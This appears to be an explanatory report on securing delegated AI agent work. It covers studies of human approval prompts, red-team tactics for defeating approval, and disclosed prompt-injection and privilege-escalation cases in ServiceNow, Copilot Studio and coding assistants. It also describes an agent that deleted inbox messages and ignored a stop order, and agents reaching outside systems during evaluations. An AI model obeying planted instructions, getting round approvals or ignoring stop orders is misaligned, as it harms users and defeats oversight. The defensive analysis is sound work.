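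How many times testers need to repeat an attack depends on whether ordinary software or a model makes the decision. If software checks a signature, testers can cover the important cases with a limited set of requests, including malformed ones. If a model decides, they need many attempts and should change tactics after each refusal. Even if 25 attempts in a row fail, the true success rate could still be about 11%, assuming that the attempts are independent and equally likely to work. Attacks that have beaten a strong model are a good place to start, because CAISI found that these often worked on weaker models, but not the reverse.

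None of the four tests covers a badly timed restart by the real specialist. That needs a separate trial in which the restart happens while customers are paying. The system passes if it delays the restart or first shows the engineer how many payments it would interrupt.

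## Evidence on human approval of agent actions

Even after the shop has verified the specialist's identity and narrowed its token, it may want an engineer to decide whether to restart payments while customers are paying. That safeguard works only if the engineer gets the right information and reads it. Most of the evidence on whether people do this comes from software developers, who have answered more approval prompts than anyone else.

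### Three things a person can approve

An engineer can approve the delegation itself, a class of actions in advance, or one action when an agent requests it. Zhou and Zhang call the delegation a "grant", which passes on part of a user's authority under stated conditions. They use "approval" only for an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or expands the grant.

Products can let users approve one action or set a rule for later ones in the same prompt. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a coding agent, Codex, whose users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. The second option covers commands that nobody has seen yet, though the user was looking at only one.

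When several agents stand between the engineer and the action, each decision needs different information:

| What the engineer approves | Example at the shop | What the engineer needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| The delegation | "Find out why checkout is slow and fix it if that is safe" | Which agents may take part, whether they may start others, the most that each may do, and when their authority ends |
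| A class of actions | Agents on this task may read payments logs | Which agents and systems the rule covers, how long it lasts, and the most harmful action it would allow |
| One action | Restart payments now | The original objective, the exact command and target, the agent that will run it, the agents that passed on the request, and the effect on customers at this moment |

AGNTCY argues that a person approving a single action needs to see both the objective they delegated and the specific action requested by an agent several steps down the chain, because neither alone is enough to judge by. In A2A, a task pauses in the TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED state when it needs authorisation, and agents may reword the request as they pass it up the chain. The approver should therefore get the exact command from the software that will execute it.

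Users often can't see what sub-agents further down the delegation chain are doing. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee said of sub-agents' actions and instructions, "honestly, you can't really perceive that". Another approved a request expecting one action, but the agent did something different.

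### How often people say yes

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of requests deserved refusal. Anthropic's stronger evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They evidently read some requests, although many of those rejections may reflect a preference for a different design rather than a safety concern.

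Many users also reduce the number of prompts they see. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Often the rule covered any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The 97% figure therefore covers only the prompts that users still received.

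Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching and intervening, and that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters.

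This is a reasonable way to supervise code edits, which are easy to undo, but a restart cuts off customers before anyone can interrupt it. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, so the higher interruption rate is better evidence that people were checking the quality of the work than that they were watching for danger. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from the others from the start.

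*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) avoided that last problem by following the same 400 reviewers over time as they judged code changes that AI agents had submitted to public projects in 2025. Between the first and second halves of each reviewer's record, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Sorting the reviews by the reviewer's experience showed a larger rise, from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects declined over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

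Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of code quality. If the agents improved, it would be sensible for reviewers to approve more and comment less. The median time to review also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which suggests a growing backlog. Reviewers who are short of time may behave like reviewers who have stopped paying attention, but the two problems would need different remedies.

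### What people say about their own care

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% of those asked about permission requests said they read them carefully. A third said they skimmed them, and about a fifth said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. Most said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

Developers who review generated code carefully do not necessarily review an agent's actions carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as running privileged commands and reading secret files. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance.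 Reviewing the finished code would not reveal that the agent had read a password file while producing it.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much the developers used agents. They can't show what caused it, but the result gives little support to the idea that warning people about incidents will make them read approval prompts.

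Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve several of the riskier action types without close review. Developers who gave agents more independence tended to approve more requests without close review, so people who delegate the most may pay the least attention to approval prompts.

These are self-reports from volunteers, and Wu and colleagues had to discard well over half of their 583 submissions. Respondents probably overstate how careful they are, since most people dislike admitting that they click without reading.

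### How often people catch a harmful request

Anthropic tested how often people refuse dangerous commands by hiring 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

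Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that people approved. People blocked only six that the reviewer allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, less than one percentage point more than the reviewer alone.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and had little to lose, whereas an on-call engineer knows what the payments service does. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with consent fatigue, but it may also reflect that people who get through 50 prompts are faster and less careful workers. Anthropic published the comparison to justify making automatic review the default, so an independent replication with engineers working on their own systems would be valuable.

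People did better in an experiment with fewer prompts and milder harms. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Of its 18 actions, seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading bank transactions. One group reviewed every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

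| Method | Average prompts | Excess actions blocked | Excess actions approved when the person was asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model refers some actions | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The model referred all seven excess actions to a person, so every failure in the second group was a person's decision. Cutting the prompts from 18 to ten did not improve those decisions. But 18 prompts may be too few to cause fatigue, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to someone who sees a hundred.

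People who wrote their own rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which postponed the decision, and then usually approved the action when asked. Of the 148 excess actions that ran in this group, a person had approved 133. Some participants may have liked the extra help. In the first group, 88% accepted an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% accepted a public post about the trip. These figures therefore measure whether people keep an agent to its task rather than whether they notice a dangerous command.

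### Letting software approve

Coding-agent developers have responded by automating many approvals. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version for Codex. A separate agent reviews actions that would take the coding agent outside its sandbox, an isolated area where it can work freely.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar design in more detail. A second model reviews the agent's proposed commands. This reviewer receives the commands and the user's messages, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to persuade the reviewer to approve a command, and text planted in a log doesn't reach the reviewer. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and outputs made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went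 beyond the user's request.

Delegation creates an extra problem for this reviewer. Inside a sub-agent's session, the orchestrator's instruction appears where the user's message would be, so any task looks as if the user had authorised it. Anthropic's software therefore checks the task when the orchestrator delegates it, while the user's words are still available, and can refuse it. The software also reviews everything the sub-agent did once it finishes, but can then only attach a warning to the results. That warning comes too late if the sub-agent has already restarted payments, so each command also needs a check before it runs.

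In an early test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it might treat "clean up" as consent to overwrite shared work. A reviewer at the shop could misread "Fix it if that is safe" in the same way.

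Results from real use are encouraging but harder to interpret. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from the company Trajectory Labs. With automatic review on, none of the attacks on three Claude models succeeded, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the review had almost nothing to stop. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is better evidence of a reviewer's value. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with Codex's automatic review, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI has since updated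 that reviewer.

Anthropic itself still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and restarting a live payments service is clearly one of those.

### How Microsoft's testers got past approval

Microsoft's AI Red Team defeated human approval more consistently than any other control. The testers wore people down with repeated requests. They also exploited systems in which a model decides whether to ask for approval. In other cases, they reached harmful results through small steps, none of which clearly needed review. In several exercises, the attack required no human action after the agent started. More attentive approvers would not have stopped those attacks, because the approvers never received a prompt.

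One remedy is to split compound actions before approval. A request to "free memory on payments" might involve deleting temporary files, changing a limit and restarting the service. An engineer who sees these separately can accept the first two and refuse the restart. Splitting creates more prompts, though, and may make it harder to notice when steps that look harmless separately are harmful together. The engineer should see the whole sequence on one screen, with a separate choice for each consequential step.

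The prompt should also describe the actual tool call. A compromised agent can label a restart "routine maintenance", and an uncompromised one can be wrong about what its command does. Microsoft recommends generating the summary from the underlying call, much as Anthropic's reviewer ignores the agent's account. Few people can judge a long line of code at a glance, so the prompt needs more than the literal command. Ordinary software could translate the restart call into "Restart payments in production" and add the number of open payments from the shop's records.

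Microsoft suggests scaling review to how reversible an action is and how much it could affect. Reading logs might need no prompt, restarting a test server might need one click, and restarting live payments might need a named engineer's approval. Few actions may need the strictest treatment. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and estimated that 0.8% appeared irreversible. But the shop has to judge the effect as well as the command, because restarting the payments service could permanently lose customers it interrupts, even though the service itself recovers.

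Approval prompts should also follow fixed rules rather than rely on the agent to decide when to ask. Yan recounts a case in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. If the payments platform refuses every restart that lacks an approval, the agent can't skip asking, but the rule still depends on recognising restarts. When Yan used a model to sort tools by their descriptions, simulated "never" rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked.

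Finally, Microsoft advises monitoring how often agents ask for approval. A sudden burst of requests may be an attempt to tire the approver, and the shop could pause the agent instead of prompting the engineer again. Microsoft reports no tests of how much these remedies help, so the argument for them is based on how the attacks worked.

### An invented example of the arithmetic

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engineer at the shop receives 120 prompts a day, one of which is harmful. The engineer reads 20% of prompts carefully and detects 80% of harmful requests when reading carefully. Better rules then cut the prompts to ten a day, and the engineer reads 90% of them carefully.

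```
120 prompts a day:  0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16
 10 prompts a day:  0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72
```

The engineer's chance of catching the harmful request rises from 16% to 72% if it is among the ten prompts, but falls to 36% if the rules include it only half the time. If they include it less than about 22% of the time, the engineer would do better with all 120 prompts. Ten prompts chosen at random would include the harmful request only 8% of the time, and the engineer would catch it 6% of the time overall.

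Even a 72% chance of stopping a harmful request is poor protection when the action is irreversible. If one such request arrives on each of five working days, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 81%.

A filter's effectiveness also depends on what happens to the requests it flags. Suppose the filter recognises 89% of harmful requests. If it blocks them outright, it stops 89%. If it sends them to the engineer, who catches 72% of those, only 64% of all harmful requests are stopped. Asking a person makes sense when some flagged requests are legitimate, as an urgent restart might be, but the shop will miss more attacks.

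### Binding an approval to one operation

Even if an engineer reads a prompt carefully and approves the right action, an agent can use that approval for a different action. A signature can prevent this if it covers the exact operation.

The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google developed as an extension for protocols such as A2A and MCP, uses signed records called mandates. As South described it in October 2025, the user's instruction, such as "buy a black office chair for no more than $200", first becomes an Intent Mandate. When the agent finds a chair, the user approves that specific purchase by signing a Cart Mandate. If someone disputes the payment, the two records show what the user asked for and what they agreed to buy.

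For pre-authorised tasks, the agent can create the Cart Mandate itself if the purchase exactly meets the conditions of the Intent Mandate. The user has then approved a class of purchases in advance, but no person has reviewed the specific item. If the user asked for a comfortable chair below a certain price, software could check the price, but the agent would decide whether the chair was comfortable. A merchant or payment company that wants proof of fresh consent must therefore distinguish a Cart Mandate that the user signed from one that the agent created.

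SUDP, a proposal that Zhou and Zhang describe in their survey, applies a similar idea to operations in general. The user approves a standardised description of one operation. A separate program, the custodian, holds the credentials, checks the approval and carries out the matching operation. If the specialist presents an approval to restart payments but requests anything else, the custodian refuses. The specialist never holds the password for the payments platform, so a thief can't steal it from the specialist.

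This arrangement protects the engineer's decision but doesn't improve it. If the screen shows the agent's friendly description while the engineer signs a different operation, the signature makes a mistake look like firm consent. The approval device should therefore build its text from the data it signs. The custodian also becomes an attractive target because it holds everyone's credentials.

Approvals can also go out of date, and Zhou and Zhang warn that a delayed operation may still be pending when its approval is no longer valid. The engineer might approve a restart when three customers are paying, but the job could then wait in a queue until four hundred are. An expiry time reduces this risk. The shop could also put a condition in the signed operation, such as "fewer than ten open payments", and have the custodian check it immediately before acting.

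### Fewer prompts or approval at every step

South argues for fewer prompts partly because one person could have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day. In South's example, an analyst tells an agent to move an advertising budget to where it will attract the most clicks, and the agent makes hundreds of changes within seconds, too fast for anyone to read a prompt for each. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but South argues that people cannot approve every autonomous action, and that trying to do so causes consent fatigue, which makes them less safe.

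South proposes that people approve limits or a stated intention instead, that software enforce the resulting permissions, and that unusual requests go to a person on a trusted device. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test supports South's account of the problem. In Yan's experiment, however, people who could set limits in advance mostly chose to be asked later, which raises doubts about the proposed solution. An organisation may do better to have specialists write the rules than to expect every user to do so.

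The argument for approving every consequential step is that choosing which prompts to show is itself a security decision, and the approver can't see mistakes in that choice. Microsoft's testers reached serious outcomes through steps that each looked too minor to review. Asking before the first irreversible step also lets the engineer stop early, which avoids some cases where a later refusal would leave the user stranded partway through the job.

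These positions mostly agree about routine and exceptional actions, since few people want a prompt for every log file and South still sends exceptional requests to a person. They differ over actions in the middle, such as changing a memory limit. For those, the shop should ask what could happen without a review. If the platform keeps the change within a safe range and can reverse it, a prompt adds little and takes attention the engineer needs for the restart. If the platform doesn't restrict the change, removing the prompt would leave it unchecked, so the shop should add the restriction first.

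The shop shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as permission to stop asking. Salerno and colleagues point out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. They also recommend letting users say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach, because an agent that receives only "no" may try to reach the same result another way.

A fixed rule requiring human approval every time is justified for the payments restart, because the action is rare and a mistake can't be fully undone. The shop can use Anthropic's method to test whether its engineers read the prompt. It could occasionally insert a harmless fake request to restart the wrong service, record who refuses it, and compare results from quiet and busy days.

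## Vulnerabilities and incidents in deployed products

An approval prompt gives no protection if the product never shows it or if an impostor can answer it, and researchers have demonstrated both failures in commercial products. Nearly all the public cases involving delegation are vulnerabilities that someone demonstrated without harming a real victim. They differ from attacks, in which someone exploits a weakness against a real target, and from accidents, in which an agent exceeds its limits without being attacked. News reports sometimes confuse these categories, which makes a possible harm look like one that has already happened.

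### ServiceNow agents that recruited stronger agents

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to handle support tickets and other internal requests, and its Now Assist product adds AI agents to that software. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that researchers at AppOmni, which sells security tools for such software, had found a vulnerability that could let an agent with a harmless job recruit a more powerful one to carry out an attacker's instructions.

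The cause was a feature called agent discovery. When a Now Assist agent can't finish a task alone, an orchestrator looks for another agent that can help. Discovery requires a language model that supports it, agents on the same team, and a second agent set as "discoverable". All three conditions held by default. ServiceNow's software automatically grouped agents published to the same chat channel into a team, so an administrator could unintentionally connect a ticket-sorting agent to one that edits records.

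AppOmni created a test user who could open tickets but not read other people's, and that user hid instructions in a new ticket. When an administrator triggered the sorting agent on that ticket, the agent followed the instructions and recruited a record-management agent, which copied the text of a restricted ticket into the user's own, where the user could read it. In other tests, planted instructions led agents to make a user an administrator or to email records out. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

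The agents used the administrator's authority because, by default, Now Assist agents have the privileges of whoever starts the interaction, not those of whoever wrote the text they read. This makes the incident a confused deputy attack. David C's rule would have stopped it, because the ticket's author had no right to read the restricted ticket. ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* presents running tools as the logged-in user as an aid to accountability, but here a log kept on that basis would name the administrator as the person who copied the restricted ticket.

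Nobody asked the administrator to approve the copying. According to AppOmni, the attack works only when tools run autonomously, and in supervised mode the administrator would have seen each action before it ran. ServiceNow's *Important considerations for using Now Assist for IT Service Management* tells customers to take an extra step before running its agents autonomously, so someone may have chosen full autonomy, although discovery was on by default.

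ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and clarified its documentation. Aaron Costello, who found the problem, agreed that it was not a bug in the AI and called it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". It is therefore up to customers to fix this. They can supervise powerful tools and put agents with different jobs in separate teams. They can also use role masking, which limits the roles an agent may use while it runs a tool. This works like the agent's ceiling in the intersection rule, but it wouldn't help if the record-management agent's normal job included reading every ticket.

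### BodySnatcher

AppOmni also found the second ServiceNow vulnerability, which it named BodySnatcher. Companies can connect outside programs, such as a chatbot in Slack, to ServiceNow's chatbot. ServiceNow had extended this connection to outside AI agents as part of its support for A2A. An outside program had to present a secret, and ServiceNow's software then linked the person using that program to a ServiceNow account.

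AppOmni found that ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer. Anyone who presented it could impersonate any user by giving that user's email address, without a password or a second login step. The flaw was in ordinary software, but it resembled a case in *Agents of Chaos* in which an AI model accepted a display name as proof of identity. The attack went through ServiceNow's older chatbot connection. ServiceNow's A2A entry point required a login, so the flaw was not in A2A itself.

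The identity flaw alone would have done limited damage, because an outsider could send support staff a message in an administrator's name but could not receive the reply. The AI agents made the flaw critical. ServiceNow gave every customer that installed the software an example agent that could create records in any table. An outsider could run this agent even if the customer had never published it to a chat channel. AppOmni showed that an outsider with no account could use it to create a new user and make that user an administrator. The agent acted with the authority of the administrator whose email address the outsider had supplied.

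This agent's record-creating tool ran in supervised mode, so the agent paused for approval before creating the user and again before assigning the administrator role. But the software accepted approval from the conversation the impostor had opened and did not require an answer from the real administrator. The impostor told the agent to proceed both times without seeing the questions. Supervised mode, AppOmni's main remedy for the discovery problem, therefore works only if the product verifies who is answering. A prompt sent to the administrator's registered phone would have reached the right person.

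AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. A week later ServiceNow issued a fix, replaced the shared secret, removed the example agent and emailed its customers. AppOmni says that customers on ServiceNow's cloud don't need to do anything more, but TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* quotes an advisory that limits the October update to "the majority of hosted instances". MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), ServiceNow's entry in the public vulnerability register, says that some hosted customers with unusual configurations received the update separately, and urges anyone who has not applied it to do so.

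That entry, published on 12 January 2026, describes the flaw as impersonation and doesn't mention that an agent could act on the impostor's behalf. But it classifies the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which fits the example agent well. ServiceNow assigned the severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail* gives no separate assessment.

No attacks exploiting the BodySnatcher flaw in ServiceNow apps are publicly known. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation as "none" on 14 January, and Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) also reported no known cases. AppOmni warns that customers may have built the same weakness into their own integrations. It recommends requiring a second login step whenever software links an outside identity to an account, reviewing each agent before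 release, and removing unused agents.

### Coding assistants that change each other's settings

A shared folder can connect two agents even if nobody has set up communication between them. In September 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this with coding assistants in Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*. Developers often use two assistants on one project, for example so one can check the other's code. Both can write to the project's files, which may include the settings and standing instructions that each assistant loads when it starts.

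In Rehberger's demonstration, planted text caused GitHub Copilot to change Claude Code's settings, and Claude Code then ran the attacker's code the next time the developer used it. This too is a researcher's finding, not an attack in use. Some vendors had already stopped assistants from changing their own settings without permission, but *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Willison, 2025) pointed out that running several assistants in the same environment reopened the problem.

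Through the shared folder, one assistant can delegate to another without a record by changing its settings. The second assistant treats the changed file as its principal's instructions and acts with its own permissions, which may be wider than the first assistant's. If an orchestrator had handed over the task explicitly, software could have logged the sender, narrowed the token or refused the request, but a settings change involves no task or token to check.

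Suppose an engineer at an online shop uses one assistant that may only edit files and another that may also release software. The first assistant reads a customer's bug report, follows instructions hidden in it, and changes the second assistant's settings. The change remains after the first assistant is closed. The customer has influenced an agent that can alter the live checkout, but the shop's records show only an edited file.

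The attack uses the developer's authority through the second assistant. Products differ in whether they ask the developer for approval. Rehberger notes that many assistants write files without asking, and altered settings can also remove later approval prompts. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, did not consider the report severe enough for an immediate fix, though Rehberger says the company might look into better protections.

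*Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (Kaplan, 2026) reports tests in which Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each generally refused to weaken their own protections but would weaken the other's. Both products let an organisation set central rules that project files can't override, but someone has to configure these rules for every assistant. Each developer has a clear reason to protect its own product's settings and much less reason to protect a competitor's, so an organisation that runs both has to make all the assistants' settings files off limits to every assistant.

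### Agents that other agents can call unnoticed

Zenity Labs' *Connected Agents* found another unintended connection in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building business agents. The tool's Connected Agents feature, which was on by default for new agents, makes an agent available to every other agent in the same environment. Zenity built a customer support agent that sent email from its owner's mailbox, then connected a second agent that used it to send messages in the company's name. The support agent's activity page did not show the request, and its owner could not see in Copilot Studio which agents had connected to it. Only the second agent's log recorded the request, and in a real attack the attacker would control that agent.

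This was a demonstration by researchers, but the news site Cyber Security News reported that attackers were already exploiting the feature and attributed the claim to Zenity. Zenity's account describes a proof of concept and hypothetical attackers, such as an employee about to leave, but mentions no victim.

The demonstration worked because the email tool used its owner's credentials. In February, Microsoft (2026) listed this arrangement among ten risky configurations that it sees in real organisations. Everyone who uses such an agent gains its maker's permissions. Microsoft says that Copilot Studio's tools use the end user's login by default and that the software warns makers who change this, but the same post says that certain tools default to the maker's login.

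The list also includes agents whose owners have left the organisation or lost their accounts. These agents may keep running with old connections that nobody reviews. Dormant agents are a related problem, because other people can still call them after their makers have forgotten them. Microsoft observed these weaknesses at its customers, but it doesn't report how common they are or describe any attack that used them. It also sells the monitoring tools it recommends for finding them.

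### Accidents and attacks in use

Several 2026 accounts, including Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describe accidents in which agents reached outside systems during developers' security evaluations. These accidents show that an agent may be able to do more than its task authorises. In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) argues that companies should therefore ask for proof of who authorised an action, rather than only asking whether the agent can perform it.

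No confirmed attack that exploited delegation between a victim's own agents appears to be public for the six months to early December 2026. Such a case could easily be missing from news coverage, especially if the victim never learned which agent had passed on the request. Several reports from this period do describe attackers using AI agents as tools:

| Report | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
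| Spain, September | An AI agent allegedly logged in, found a vulnerability and reached personal data | Reported attack, under investigation |
| Switzerland, November | Five attacks used AI agents and four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure | Confirmed attacks in use |
| Perplexity, December | The AI company blocked an autonomous agent that was seeking its cloud credentials, while related attacks obtained credentials at two other companies | Reported attacks in use |

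The Spanish case comes from Townsend's *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (2026). The other two come from The Hacker News, in *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) and *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). These cases don't confirm that criminals have adopted the techniques AppOmni and Zenity demonstrated, because an agent that breaks into a company for its operator is a different problem from a company's own agent misusing delegated authority. The theft of cloud credentials is still relevant, because the stolen credentials may include an agent's, and a bearer token would give the thief that agent's delegated authority.

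### Which controls failed

The five product weaknesses can be compared by the control that should have stopped each one. All five are findings by researchers or a vendor, not reports of real attacks.

| Weakness | Identity | Scope | Approval | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now Assist discovery | The administrator was genuine | A weak agent could recruit a strong one | Absent when tools ran autonomously | Not tested |
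| BodySnatcher | An email address was enough to claim an account | An example agent could create any record | The impostor answered the prompt | Unused agents stayed active |
| Coding assistants | The second assistant did not check who had changed its settings | The first could write to the second's settings | Often absent, and the change could remove later prompts | The change outlasted the first assistant's session |
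| Connected Agents | The owner could not see which agents were calling | Any agent in the environment could use the owner's mailbox | None in the demonstration | The owner could not tell which connections to remove |
| Ownerless agents | No accountable owner | Old access remained | Not reported | Access outlasted the owner's employment |

Scope controls failed in every case. A stronger identity check would have stopped BodySnatcher at the start, but it would not have stopped the Now Assist request, because a genuine administrator had started the task. These cases are a reason for the shop to start by limiting what each agent can do and which agents it can call.

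Failure to revoke access was the main problem only for ownerless agents, but that probably reflects how researchers work. A demonstration that takes a few minutes can't show that an agent still has access a year after its owner left. A company can find such agents by comparing its list of agents with its list of current staff.

In *Control the Chain, Secure the System*, Kolhe (2026) draws a similar lesson about scope from the Now Assist and coding-assistant cases, and recommends tokens that lose permissions at each step and carry proof of the whole delegation chain. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software. Narrower permissions would have helped in the Now Assist case if the token for sorting a ticket had given access only to that ticket. Proof of the chain would not have been enough, since every step traced back to the real administrator. Kolhe also says that all the vulnerabilities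 left no audit trail, which overstates the problem. ServiceNow describes its agents' actions as logged, though under the user's name, and the calling agent kept a record in Zenity's similar demonstration.

### Why disclosures cannot give a rate

Public disclosures don't provide the two counts needed to calculate a failure rate, which are the number of failures and the number of opportunities for failure. BodySnatcher counts as one failure if the unit is a product defect, thousands if it is an exposed customer, and zero if it is a known attack. SecurityBrief reports that 8,400 businesses use ServiceNow, but that figure includes companies that never installed the affected software and doesn't measure how many tasks their agents pass to one another.

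The published cases are not a representative sample. Researchers choose which products to examine, and AppOmni specialises in business software of this kind. AppOmni (2025) launched a product to protect ServiceNow's agents in the same month that the discovery findings became public. ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour in one case and fixed the flaw in the other, so AppOmni's commercial interest does not make the findings false. But that interest and AppOmni's specialism help explain why two of the best-documented cases involve ServiceNow, so the cases are not evidence that ServiceNow is less safe than its competitors.

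A tally of officially fixed vulnerabilities could omit both ServiceNow's agent discovery, which the company classed as intended behaviour, and the coding-assistant report, which Microsoft did not treat as urgent. Zenity's demonstration shows that victims can also miss an attack if they check only the log of the agent that was called. CISA entered "none" for BodySnatcher two days after the public record appeared, so the entry can include only attacks that somebody had noticed by then.

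Estimating how often delegated tasks break a rule would require vendors to publish how many tasks their agents delegate and how many of those break one. The counts would have to use logs from both the agent that requests a task and the agent that carries it out.

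## Tabletop exercises for delegated AI work

A company that discovers a software weakness like those in ServiceNow's and Microsoft's products during an incident has to make decisions quickly. Somebody must stop the agents, withdraw their access and tell affected customers. Companies can rehearse these decisions in a tabletop exercise, a guided discussion in which staff work through an invented incident without touching live systems.

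### How an exercise runs

The *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (2006), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the usual method. A facilitator presents a scenario to the people who would handle the real emergency, then asks about their roles, their decisions and how they would coordinate. At set times the facilitator adds new facts, called injects, such as a cloud provider going offline or a journalist asking for a statement. According to CoSN's *Facilitating a Tabletop Incident Response Exercise* (2025), groups typically get five to ten minutes to discuss each one. The facilitator also has to draw out quieter participants. In an exercise about agents, one of them may be the only developer who knows that a sub-agent keeps its token overnight.

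A note-taker records each decision and when the group made it. Afterwards the group turns these notes into a list of changes, each with an owner and a deadline. *The ENISA Cybersecurity Exercise Methodology* (Romano, 2026) summarises the EU cybersecurity agency's method in six phases: initiation, design, preparation, execution, evaluation and follow-up. ENISA (2026) puts the evaluation plan in the preparation phase, so organisers choose what to measure before the discussion starts.

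NIST's guide separates a tabletop from two other events that people often confuse with it:

| Event | What happens | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Staff discuss what they would do | The security lead explains how to withdraw the specialist's access |
| Functional exercise | Staff perform their duties in a simulated environment | The security lead withdraws the access on an isolated copy of the system |
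| Test | Staff measure a system against a number | The payments platform must refuse the specialist within ten seconds |

In an afternoon, a tabletop exercise can establish whether the on-call engineer may switch off the orchestrator on the shop's busiest evening of the year, whether the only administrator who can revoke its access is on a plane, and who tells customers whether to pay again. The answers depend on people and contracts, so a red team usually can't provide them, though it can find out whether the payments platform accepts a false specialist.

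### The two CISA exercises

On 13 June 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. They came from companies including OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palo Alto Networks, and from agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency. Officials from other governments also took part, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

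The scenario was a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system, and participants worked through how their organisations would share information and respond together. CISA initially kept the details private but later published the scenario document, which WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* describes as having three modules. The clearest lesson officials reported was whom to contact during an AI incident. Clayton Romans of CISA told Axios that the exercise helped the agency identify its contacts at each company and helped the companies identify theirs in government.

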